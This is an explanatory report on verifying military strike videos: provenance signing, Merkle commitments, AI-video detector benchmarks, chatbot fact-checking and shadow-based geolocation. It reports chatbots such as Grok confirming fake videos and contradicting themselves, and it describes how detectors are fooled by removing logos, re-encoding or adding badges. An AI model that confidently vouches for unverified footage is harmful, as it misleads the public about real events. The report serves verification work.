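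The American military publishes much of its footage through the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service (DVIDS), an online library that anyone can use. A typical entry is U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, April 26, 2026* (2026). It has a 15-second clip, a paragraph of text and these fields:

- Date taken: 26 April 2026
- Date posted: 26 April 2026, 21:24
- Location: "UNDISCLOSED LOCATION"
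- Credit: "Courtesy Video", with no named author
- A filename, a video number and a longer reference number, 260427-D-D0465-4682

According to the text, three men died in the strike, which took place in the Eastern Pacific. The page doesn't give the coordinates, the hour, the type of aircraft or sensor, the length of the original recording or a list of edits. It also doesn't mention a signed record or give a hash of the file, though computing a hash takes a second and would reveal nothing secret.

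The reference number begins with 27 April, a day later than the "date taken". In the entry for a strike on 29 May, archived by Airwars (2026), the number also begins a day later, with 30 May. Time zones probably explain both mismatches. If the posting times are US Eastern, both videos went up after midnight in Universal Time, which the computer generating the numbers may use. The mismatches are therefore not suspicious, but they show that these fields are weak evidence of when a strike happened, because nobody outside the military can tell which clock each one came from.

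Airwars archived the page on 30 May, so an organisation outside the military can show what the page contained the day after the strike. The archived copy is a crude substitute for a trusted timestamp, and it would help if the military later changed the text or took the page down, as the coalition against ISIS did with its videos.

The standard text has also become vaguer about location. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, Dec. 29, 2025* (2025) places the boat "in international waters", but the otherwise very similar April and May texts omit the phrase. The December page links to five more strike videos from March and April 2026. The six clips run from 11 to 33 seconds and total less than two minutes. The site can evidently host longer videos, because the same list includes more than five minutes of footage of American medical staff in Guyana.

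### Committing to an hour of video

The camera's hash covers the whole recording, so a viewer who has only 15 seconds of it can't recompute the hash. Even with a perfect chain of C2PA records, the viewer has to trust that the press office's software correctly identified the long recording as the clip's source.

A Merkle tree, a standard way of combining many hashes into one, would close that gap. Take a 60-minute recording:

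1. The drone's software cuts the recording into 3,600 one-second pieces and hashes each of them.
2. It adds 496 blank entries to bring the total to 4,096, which is 2 to the power of 12.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048 hashes. It repeats this until, after 12 rounds, a single 32-byte hash is left, called the root.
4. The ministry immediately publishes the root and the number of pieces, with a signature and a trusted timestamp.

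The root reveals nothing about the video, but changing any second of the video would change the root. When the ministry releases one second, it also supplies the 12 hashes needed to recompute the root, one for each level of the tree. These take up 12 × 32 = 384 bytes. A viewer hashes the released second, joins the result to the first of the 12 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the published root, that second was part of the recording when the ministry published the root.

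The order in which the hashes are combined also shows where the piece falls in the recording. If the ministry releases seconds 1,801 to 1,815, everyone can see that it has held back the 1,800 seconds before them and the 1,785 after. The ministry can also prove that no pieces follow number 3,600 by showing that all later entries are blank, without releasing any video.

After the first boat strike, on 2 September 2025, a published root would have let people ask for the unreleased hour of video on the first day, instead of learning months later that it existed.

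The ministry would have to release each second of video exactly as the software hashed it, because any cropping or blurring would break the match. To release blurred footage, it could have the drone automatically produce a blurred version and commit to that as well. The method covers only the recordings that the ministry chooses to commit to, so it would not cover footage from an undisclosed second drone or the minutes before the software started.

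A ministry could also commit to fake footage, but it would need to have the whole hour ready when it published the root, before it knew what witnesses would say or satellite images would show. That is much harder than making 15 seconds of video a week later, although it will get easier as AI models improve.

This needs no new mathematics. C2PA's specification already uses Merkle trees to hash some video files, and version 2.3 added support for live video. IPTC reported in July 2026 that several companies had successfully demonstrated live signing, but nobody was yet using it in production.

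### How the systems in use have performed

In the best-documented failure, a Nikon camera signed pictures it hadn't taken. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III attach C2PA records to photographs. A photographer who goes by Horshack soon found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several images into one, could make it sign an image from elsewhere. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

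The problem was harder to fix than Nikon's announcement suggested. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a signed file that was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. The suspension only stopped new users from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service. Online validators kept accepting those pictures because they didn't check whether the certificate had been revoked, even though C2PA's own code could.

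The signatures were valid and the files hadn't changed since the camera signed them, but the camera had recorded the wrong source for the picture. The same could happen with a drone if someone fed a synthetic picture into the cable between the sensor and the signing chip.

C2PA has since tightened its rules. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a programme that tests cameras, software, validators and certificate authorities against published security requirements before listing them. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, but files signed while an old certificate was in force still count as valid under the older rules. Viewers will therefore see signatures of two standards for some years.

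Platforms mostly use the records to label AI-generated videos and do much less to confirm real ones. ChannelX (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, partly by reading Content Credentials. This works when the maker of a video used a mainstream generator and left the record in place. It is little use against a propagandist, who will remove the record, and it doesn't help confirm that a real video of a strike is real.

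It would help to know how often provenance records survive from camera to viewer. 小寺's account of an October 2026 conference in Tokyo gives broadcasters five tasks: sign at the moment of filming, use the organisation's identity, check what the content-management system keeps, demand C2PA support from suppliers, and measure how often records survive inside their own systems. A defence ministry could adopt the same list almost unchanged.

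Some evidence suggests that viewers respond to the labels. IPTC cites a MediaFutures study of about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway which found, according to its title, that provenance labels "increase trust in digital news platforms". But people can trust a platform more without getting better at judging what it shows them. If a label made people readier to believe a signed strike video, it would do so even when the caption was false. A useful experiment for strike footage would show viewers authentic clips with true and false captions and test whether the label helped them tell which captions were true.

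### Official guidance and European law

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts recommended the technology in NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), an information sheet that explains the standard and favours the "durable" version, which adds a watermark and a fingerprint. The stated aims in the Australian Signals Directorate's copy (2025) include discussing the importance of "early and widespread adoption" and describing uses beyond photojournalism. The NSA later took down its press release about the guidance but left the guidance online, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials*.

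The sheet is advice and doesn't oblige the Pentagon to sign anything. At least one part of the US government has tried the technology in public. Digimarc's *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025) describes how the American embassy in Conakry, Guinea, attaches Content Credentials and watermarks to its images so that Guineans can check them. Digimarc supplied the watermarks, so its praise is weak evidence, but the project does show that a government office can sign what it publishes. Signing is simpler for an embassy than for a drone unit because an embassy has no secret sensor data to remove.

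The European Union's AI Act addresses the opposite problem, unlabelled AI-generated material. Its transparency rules began to apply in 2026, according to *AI Labels Everywhere*, a guide for marketers (Satish M, 2026). IPTC reports that the accompanying code of practice recommends combining watermarks with C2PA records. The rules cover the marking of AI output, so they wouldn't lead a ministry to sign a real recording. They may reduce accidental sharing of AI clips. They might have helped with the fake video of Evin prison that Israel's foreign minister posted, if its maker had used a compliant tool and left the mark in place.

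Signing poses a risk to witnesses that it doesn't pose to governments. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. When she later wants to pass damning footage to reporters anonymously, the provenance record may identify her. World Privacy Forum, a research group, raises a related concern that the specification makes signing optional and lets people remove sensitive data, but the companies that build products may not respect either choice.

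Under IPTC's approach, a news organisation can check who the source is and then sign the footage in its own name. This is probably the best option available, but it requires witnesses to find a newsroom they trust. The man who filmed smoke over the Gulf of Venezuela after the November 2025 strike had a phone but no press office. If viewers learn to distrust unsigned video, they will distrust witnesses like him before they distrust the Pentagon.

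### Would signing settle disputes over official footage?

The case for thinking so rests on four premises:

1. The camera signs each recording as it makes it, and nobody can trick it or steal its key.
2. The record reaches the people who doubt the footage, or they can recover it.
3. Those people accept the list of approved signers.
4. Their dispute is about whether the footage is authentic.

If all four premises hold, a valid record ends the dispute. The first premise failed in the Nikon episode, and the second failed when LinkedIn stripped provenance records from images. Both are engineering problems, and the tests for new products and the work on watermarks should reduce them.

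The third premise is political. C2PA's steering committee consists mostly of American companies, although C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined. Iran has little reason to accept a trust list from such a body as proof of what an American drone recorded. The specification lets users add authorities they choose, so Iran could run its own list. Each side would then have footage that its own software marked as trusted.

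The fourth premise is false in most of the cases investigators have documented. The coalition's clip of the Razzo houses in Mosul was authentic. Russia's defence ministry put its Syrian videos on its own YouTube channel, and hardly anyone doubted they were Russian. All 30 misdescribed clips could have carried valid signatures. Signing helps far more against a stranger who fakes a video and attributes it to a ministry.

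The main objection to signed provenance records is that the signer is the party whose claim is in doubt. A ministry owns the drone, the signing key and the computers in between, so it can sign a synthetic video. C2PA's trust model covers only the signer's identity, and viewers still have to decide whether the signer's statements are true. When a clip is on a ministry's official account, viewers already know who released it, so the signature adds little until the clip circulates elsewhere.

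This objection is right about what a signature proves, but a signature also constrains the ministry that makes it. Russia's defence ministry deleted its video-game "evidence" within hours, and the coalition's press officer could find no log entry for a strike that the coalition itself had posted on YouTube. A ministry can't plausibly disown a file it has signed, and anyone who saved a copy can prove where it came from. A signed statement of the strike's coordinates would be even more useful, because outsiders could check it against satellite images and wreckage.

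A ministry with nothing to hide would lose little by publishing a root hash after every strike, while one that planned to mislead people would have good reason to refuse. Once other militaries published theirs, refusing would be modest evidence of deception. It is not evidence now, because no military routinely publishes root hashes yet.

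## What detectors, viewers and chatbots can tell from the video alone

Strike footage generally reaches the public without a signed record, so people who doubt a clip have to start with the video itself. They can look for mistakes, ask a chatbot, or use a detector, software that estimates from the picture or sound whether a file is synthetic. People and many detectors do only somewhat better than guessing on current synthetic video. A hidden watermark from an AI generator can nearly prove that AI was involved, but anyone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

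### How detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on thousands of real and synthetic clips to learn whatever differences separate them. Often the difference is a faint pattern in the fine detail, which generators leave when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size. A classifier therefore needs a file that still has its fine detail, and training examples that resemble the output of the generator in question. Some newer classifiers are built on vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words, and give reasons for their verdicts.

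Motion and physics checks measure how the picture changes between frames. A detector called D3, for example, checks whether the rate of change itself varies unnaturally, by analogy with acceleration in Newtonian mechanics. These checks need consecutive frames, preferably at the original frame rate.

Sensor-noise analysis looks for traces of a physical camera. Some pixels on a sensor are slightly more sensitive than others, so everything the camera records has the same faint pattern. Matching a clip to a camera requires other footage from that camera, which outsiders rarely have for a military drone. A related method looks for patches where the noise doesn't match the rest of the frame, as might happen if someone pasted in a boat. Both methods work less well on compressed video.

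Watermark readers scan for hidden marks such as Google's SynthID, which is made of pixel changes too small to see. These tools work only on copies in which the mark has survived, and each usually detects marks only from developers that use the same system. Because the mark is in the picture, it can survive an upload to X, which deletes C2PA records.

### Results on current generators

Researchers often grade detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. A detector that only guessed would score 50%.

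*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 detectors on more than 440,000 videos and found that they performed poorly on videos from unfamiliar generators. One classifier trained on videos from the generator Open-Sora had an AUC of 100% on other Open-Sora clips, but 49% on clips from another generator, Wan 2.1. The benchmark left out Sora 2 and Veo 3, two of the best-known generators at the time, so its results may well overstate how well the detectors work.

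*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on newer generators, using footage much closer to a strike claim. The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and gave the first frame of each to nine generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. A propagandist could likewise take a real photo of a place and animate an attack on it. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 68% to 99% in earlier tests, but here they averaged between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of the real clips, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes on average, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

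Some detectors had learned shortcuts. The accuracy of Skyra, a vision-language detector, fell to about 55% when Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps in its instructions with frame numbers, which suggests it had relied partly on timing rather than the picture. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) removed the visible logos that commercial generators put on their videos, and detectors' accuracy on Sora 2 clips fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

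Sharing a clip makes fakes harder to detect. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video on social media by re-encoding it, shrinking it, cutting it to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. The share of fakes that vision-language detectors caught fell from 46% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips cut the catch rate from 30% to 14%, though the scene was unchanged. A defence ministry's logo could plausibly have the same effect.

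In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, 70% of them fake, after re-encoding each one to 20 times with the settings of platforms such as X and WhatsApp. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. WaveRep's AUC was 93% before any re-encoding but fell close to 50%, the level of chance, after five rounds. D3's AUC stayed near 69% regardless of re-encoding, but at its normal setting it flagged 44% of real videos as fake. Investigators should therefore test the earliest copy available, such as the one on the military's own site, rather than one forwarded through several WhatsApp groups.

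Some evidence suggests that better training could reduce the problem. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a detector whose average AUC stayed above 92% after fairly strong compression, but the videos were compressed only once, not five times. A Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), speculates that the company's detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Someone faking a strike would try to fool them and could use a generator Microsoft has never seen.

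### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector is much better than most of these, flagging 90% of fakes and only 10% of genuine clips. Suppose also that 2% of official strike videos are fake, though nobody has measured the real figure. Out of 10,000 official videos, 200 are then fake and 9,800 genuine. The detector flags 180 of the fakes and 980 of the genuine clips, so the chance that a flagged clip is fake is 180 ÷ 1,160, or about 16%. It passes 20 fakes and 8,820 genuine clips, so the chance that an unflagged clip is fake is 20 ÷ 8,840, or about 0.2%.

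The likelihood ratio of a flag is always 90 ÷ 10 = 9, but the conclusion depends heavily on how common fakes were to begin with:

| Share of videos that are fake | Chance that a flagged clip is fake | Chance that an unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

A detector's flag should worry a viewer much more when the clip comes from an anonymous account in the first week of a war than when it comes from a ministry that has posted hundreds of real videos.

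This calculation comes out worse with WaveRep's results. If the detector catches 14% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips, and 2% of videos are fake, then a flagged clip has a 22% chance of being fake. An unflagged clip has a 1.7% chance, barely lower than the 2% the viewer started with, so "no AI detected" from such a detector is almost no evidence that a clip is genuine.

The 10% false-alarm rate in the example is not unusually high. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, gave five popular detection tools 15 authentic photos related to the Iran war. The tools labeled the photos AI-generated 13% of the time, and one tool mislabeled 40% of them. The sample is small, and judging still photos is a different task from judging video.

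### Infrared footage

Nobody seems to have published a test of AI-video detectors on infrared or monochrome footage, although most strike footage is one or both. The benchmarks above use ordinary web video and news footage, most of it in colour. There are reasons to expect detectors both to flag real strike footage as fake and to pass fake footage as real.

Infrared drone footage could cause more false alarms, because the camera may zoom, refocus and record a noisy picture. When Liu and colleagues tested D3 on real clips with common camera faults, such as grainy noise or repeated refocusing, its false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points.

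But infrared fakes could also be easier to miss. One of the vision-language detectors caught only about a third as many fakes showing war, crime, disasters or security-camera footage as fakes showing other things. Liu and colleagues think this is because real footage of such events is also chaotic and of poor quality. Strike footage is also silent, which is a disadvantage because detection tools were better at recognising fake audio, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026).

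Synthetic infrared pictures are not new. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) lists several programs that convert ordinary pictures into thermal ones. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes 20,000 synthetic infrared scenes made to train software that spots drones. Some of the generated pictures had heat in the wrong places. A specialist would expect a speedboat's running engines to be hotter than its hull, so misplaced heat might be a useful clue, but only if the clip is sharp enough to tell the two apart.

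Researchers could test the main detectors properly at fairly low cost by running them on the US military's boat-strike videos and on generated imitations. The small number of real clips would limit what the test could show. Even with one clip for each of the 73 strikes disclosed by the end of November 2026, a detector that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 4%.

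### How well people do

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real 62.5% of the time. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated their rank relative to other people by 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of individual answers were more willing to share the clips and more inclined to call them real.

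These clips showed everyday scenes, but people do about as badly on crisis footage. The 20 reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study called fakes AI-generated 60% of the time and real videos AI-generated 23% of the time. A reviewer's judgment that a video is AI-generated therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability that the video is fake to about 40%. For fakes from Seedance 2.0, which were the hardest to spot, the ratio was 1.8. For 633 of the fakes, all five people who reviewed the clip judged it to be real.

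The type of fake affects how easily people recognise it, though findings conflict on how. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers recognised 79% of the fakes animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. Liang and colleagues' fakes were all animated from stills, yet people found them much harder to recognise, probably partly because the generators were better.

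Expertise in AI doesn't seem to help. Liu and colleagues had 212 students and 13 AI specialists judge 22 clips, and the specialists scored 52% while the students scored 55%. Thirteen specialists are too few for a precise comparison, but a large advantage would probably have shown up.

Knowing what the subject really looks like is more useful. When a clip appeared to show Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, PolitiFact compared the lines on its deck with those in photographs of the real ship and found that they didn't match. This kind of check can work even when the generator makes no obvious mistake, but it needs an object with known details, and a small boat in a blurred grey clip has few.

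### Chatbots as verifiers

Many people now ask chatbots whether a post is true. On X, they can do this by tagging Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a reply. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot, between February and September 2025.

During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport in Tel Aviv drew 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined the 312 replies that Grok gave to people who asked about it. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before X displayed a correction written by users, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok's accuracy then improved because it drew on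 the correction, which it cited 67 times, rather than on the video.

Grok made similar mistakes in the 2026 war. ASL19, a group that runs Iranian fact-checking projects, documented several in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026). Grok identified real footage of a strike in the Iranian town of Minab as a 2014 attack in Pakistan. When asked in English about an AI-generated clip of missiles raining down, it called the clip real and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the same clip to Gaza. ASL19 chose these examples because Grok got them wrong, so they can't be used to estimate its error rate.

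For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false claims with Sora and removed the visible logo with a free tool. They then asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each video: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the logo left in, the rates fell to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. Refusals to answer counted as failures, which is a bit harsh, as admitting ignorance is a good answer, but the chatbots disclosed that they couldn't detect AI content in only 2.5% to 13% of tests. Every video was fake, so the test can't show how often the chatbots would call a real video fake.

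Chatbots do better when they can look up what people have already established, but in the first hours after a strike there may be no fact-check to find. *Fact-check?* also cites a comparison on 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59%). The comparison covered posts in general, many of which a chatbot could check by searching for news. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, three times on the day before the 2026 war and 214 times on its second day.

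These results also become outdated quickly. When Full Fact published its own chatbot test, Google objected that the test had used outdated Gemini models and said the current version consistently debunked the same claims. Even so, asking a chatbot narrow questions about what is visible is safer. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that a chatbot can usefully read out text or list the objects in a frame, but that nobody should rely on it alone to verify a video.

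### The Kerch bridge clip and the value of a watermark

On 16 and 17 November 2026, Ukraine attacked the bridge that connects Russia to occupied Crimea. The X account Sueta posted a video of huge pieces of the bridge lying in the water. The fact-checking site Lead Stories ran the clip through two tools (*FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge*, 2026). Hive, a commercial classifier, gave a 98.6% likelihood that it contained AI-generated material. Google's reader detected a SynthID watermark and returned the message that the video "was made or edited with Google AI".

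The SynthID watermark is much better evidence than Hive's score. The score doesn't account for how common fakes are, and a classifier can mistake footage from an unusual camera for AI output. A real recording should almost never contain SynthID unless someone has run it through an AI tool that adds the mark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker, which reads the same kind of mark, found it in none of 200 real images posted to X.

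But neither tool's result was evidence of whether the bridge had been hit. As with the fake video of Evin prison, the strike was real even though the clip was synthetic. Ukraine's security service said the attack had destroyed an arch and the stretch of road under it, which is close to what Sueta's caption claimed, and the Kremlin said it would repair the bridge.

The absence of a detectable watermark is very weak evidence that a clip is real. The same test on X included 200 images from an OpenAI model, and only 36 had the watermark, mainly because OpenAI was still introducing it. At that rate, finding no watermark would lower the probability that a clip is fake only from 20% to 17%. Coverage has improved since, but EBU Spotlight notes that OpenAI's checker handles still images and audio, not video. Clips from open-weight models need not have a watermark.

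A fake video of a strike on an American base in Qatar had no SynthID mark. Payne, in *Video Does NOT Show Real Airstrike on U.S. Base in Qatar*, reports a Hive score of 83.3% and a list of errors that Gemini found, such as lighting that stayed the same during the explosion. Gemini also cited earlier fact-checks of the clip, so its verdict wasn't independent of them. The better evidence came from outside the video. Only Iranian media reported a strike on the base on 17 March 2026, and according to Gemini the clip had been circulating since early March. If that date is right, the clip can't show that strike, whether or not it was AI-generated.

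### Real footage put through an AI enhancer

Google's phrase "made or edited" covers both images generated by AI and real images altered with it. In March 2026, people shared a sharp picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot had four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark. But a video showed the same scene, and the event appears to have been genuine, according to the AFP report in Dawn. Somebody had apparently used AI to enhance a real picture, so the watermark correctly indicated that AI was used but gave no reason to doubt the event.

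Enhancement can also change what a picture seems to prove. An enhancer can't recover detail that the camera never recorded, so it adds plausible detail instead. Al-Monitor (2026) describes an AI-enhanced frame from a real video of officers shooting a man named Pretti. He was holding a phone, but some viewers saw a weapon in the enhanced version. The risk is at least as great with a blurred infrared clip of a boat, where an enhancer could make a fuel can look like a package of drugs.

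To check whether a video has been altered, investigators can find the original and compare the two frame by frame. This was impossible for the first boat-strike video, which Venezuela's interior minister dismissed as AI-generated. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity specialist, told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that a real video could test as AI-generated if someone had run it through an AI tool, and that without the original nobody could be sure either way. This fairly describes the limits of detectors, but reporters could still investigate the strike itself by talking to the victims' families.

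Partly synthetic video made to deceive is also hard for detectors. One of the models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark takes a real clip and generates what happens next. Its output was the hardest for both WaveRep and D3 to detect. In the small viewer test, students and specialists both did worse than chance on clips of this kind. A propagandist could use the same method to add an explosion to real footage of a boat.

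## Establishing where and when footage was shot

When a video shows no clear sign of AI, investigators can compare it with the place and day it is supposed to show. In geolocation, they match visible features to maps and other images to establish where the video was filmed. In chronolocation, they use shadows, weather, damage or anything else that can be dated to establish when. Both methods are very good at exposing old or misplaced footage, but they are getting worse at exposing synthetic video because a forger can start from a real picture of the right place.

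### Matching a strike video to a map

On each of the first five days of Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) released pictures or video of strikes, often without exact locations. On 17 June, for example, it said only that three missile sites were in "the Isfahan area" (IDF, 2025). Little independent information was coming out of Iran, so Maria Flannery and Derek Bowler, of the European Broadcasting Union's verification network, compared the IDF's video and graphics with Google Earth and with images from the satellite company Maxar. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, this gave them an accurate map of the nuclear sites under attack.

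Investigators usually start by searching for the earliest copy of the file. On 30 March 2026 Donald Trump posted a night-time clip of explosions and a mushroom cloud, with no caption. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Bunker-buster bombs in Isfahan* found a sharper copy that had appeared on X almost 50 minutes earlier, so Trump was probably reposting an eyewitness's video, not releasing American military footage. The journalists found no older use of the clip, which suggested that the explosions were recent. The lack of older copies helps rule out recycled footage but not synthetic video, since a newly generated clip has no older copies either.

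Investigators then list the features that don't move, such as road junctions, rooflines, pylons and ridges. In June 2025 an X account posted a video that supposedly showed the Fordo nuclear site after American bombing. Eurovision News Spotlight's *U.S. strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* used Google Earth to match two pylons in the video to an oil depot in Tehran that Israel had hit earlier that month. Small details can locate indoor footage too. In a BBC Verify post that Airwars archived, journalists identified a hospital by the purple, white and yellow flowers on its wall, which also appear in photos on Google Maps.

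Video shot from an aircraft is fairly easy to match to satellite images, because both show the same roofs and roads from above. In *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, Binnie (2025) identified the missile base in an IDF video of 14 June as the one at Khorramabad, in western Iran. Satellite images confirmed that Israel had attacked the base. Binnie also identified a factory in the IDF's pictures from the next day as Shiraz Electronics Industries, which makes radars.

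A good geolocation includes coordinates, so that other people can check it. On the first day of the war, an analyst geolocated a video of fires at the Natanz enrichment plant to the road outside, and posted the coordinates 33.738° north and 51.737° east. Airwars archived the post. Three decimal places narrow the position to about 100 metres.

A second video from another angle can confirm a match or narrow down a vague one. Another clip from Isfahan showed a mosque in the foreground, with a large dome and a curved roof. Eurovision News Spotlight identified it as the Mosalla Mosque, in the south of the city. The glow of the explosions seemed to come from further south, where there is a ridge that could be the one in Trump's clip. This was decent evidence for south-west Isfahan, but the journalists never found the exact spot, so the match could not confirm an American official's claim that the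 target was an ammunition depot.

Investigators also need to record what doesn't match. The IDF's Khorramabad video used computer graphics to show openings in a steep slope, through which Iran could launch missiles from underground. Binnie could not see the openings in satellite images. They might be covered, so this doesn't prove that the IDF invented them, but the location match supports only the claim that Israel hit the base. It was also unclear whether the strike had destroyed the tunnels.

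Confirming where footage was shot can also cast doubt on the rest of the claim. On 16 June the IDF released video of two F-14 fighters exploding at a Tehran airport and said the jets had been ready to intercept Israeli aircraft. *End of an Era*, from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, compared the clip with satellite images of the airport. The jets' unusual parking position suggested they were old airframes that no longer flew.

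### Telling the time from shadows

The sun's height depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day, so a shadow can serve as a rough clock. The formula, which NOAA's *General Solar Position Calculations* gives in an equivalent form, is:

*sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)*

Elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. Declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon, which ranges from 23.4° north in June to 23.4° south, written as −23.4°, in December. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, at 15° an hour. On level ground:

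*shadow length = height ÷ tan(elevation)*

The Iranian town of Minab is at a latitude of about 27°, and the sun's declination at the end of February is about −8°. At solar noon the hour angle is zero, so sin(elevation) = 0.454 × (−0.139) + 0.891 × 0.990 × 1 = 0.819. The sun is 55° above the horizon, and a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 10 ÷ tan 55°, or about 7.0 metres. Three hours earlier the hour angle is −45°, whose cosine is 0.707, so the elevation is 34.1° and the shadow is 14.8 metres long.

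Solar time differs from clock time. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, gives a correction for longitude and for small changes in the length of the solar day over the year. At 57° east, solar noon in late February comes at about 11:55 Iranian time.

Investigators who know where and on what date footage was shot can estimate the time of day from shadows. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) explains how to measure an object and its shadow on the screen, enter the place and date into a free tool called SunCalc, and adjust the time until the tool gives the same ratio of height to shadow length. The object's real height isn't needed. For a photograph taken in Jerusalem in October 2019, the method gave 09:37, and the camera had recorded 09:43. For a video of people watching an air strike in Yemen, it gave 16:14, and the shadows would have been clearly different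 15 minutes earlier or later.

Bellingcat lists four conditions:

- The investigator already knows the place and date.
- The shadow lies roughly at right angles to the camera's line of sight.
- The ground is level.
- The lens doesn't distort the picture much.

The astronomy is rarely the problem. NOAA's *Solar Calculation Details* puts the theoretical error for sunrise and sunset at less than a minute across most of the inhabited world. Mistakes in reading the picture are much larger. In the example above, suppose that the true solar time is 9:00 and the true shadow is 14.8 metres:

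| Source of error | Apparent shadow | Solar time it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The ground slopes down by 5° along the shadow | 17.0 m | 8:41 |
| A wide-angle lens stretches the shadow by 10% | 16.2 m | 8:47 |
| A blurred edge makes the shadow look 5% too long | 15.5 m | 8:53 |
| The shadow is 20° away from a right angle to the camera | 13.9 m | 9:09 |

Even in a perfect picture, the tip of this shadow would fade over about 30 centimetres, because the sun is about half a degree wide. Measurement errors also affect the estimated time more around midday, when shadows change slowly. At solar noon, a shadow that looks 5% too long would make the estimate wrong by 40 minutes. The investigator would also have to work out whether it was 40 minutes before noon or after, since every shadow length except the shortest occurs twice a day.

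Most shadow lengths also occur twice a year. The sun's declination is −8° in February and again in mid-October, so its height alone can't distinguish a February clip from an October one. The declination barely changes in June. It moved by only about a quarter of a degree during the 2025 war, so nobody could have used shadows to tell a strike on the first day from one on the last. Leaves, weather and damage are often better evidence of the date.

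In infrared strike footage, a dark patch beside a wall may be ground that hasn't warmed up yet, so its edge can lag behind the sun's movement.

### Why a fake should get the place wrong

A video generator will have learned from very few pictures of a side street in a provincial Iranian town. If asked for that street, it has to fill the gaps with details typical of such places. An investigator who compares the result with satellite images should find errors such as a missing junction or the wrong roofline. If this argument is right, a clip that matches a little-known place in detail is unlikely to be synthetic.

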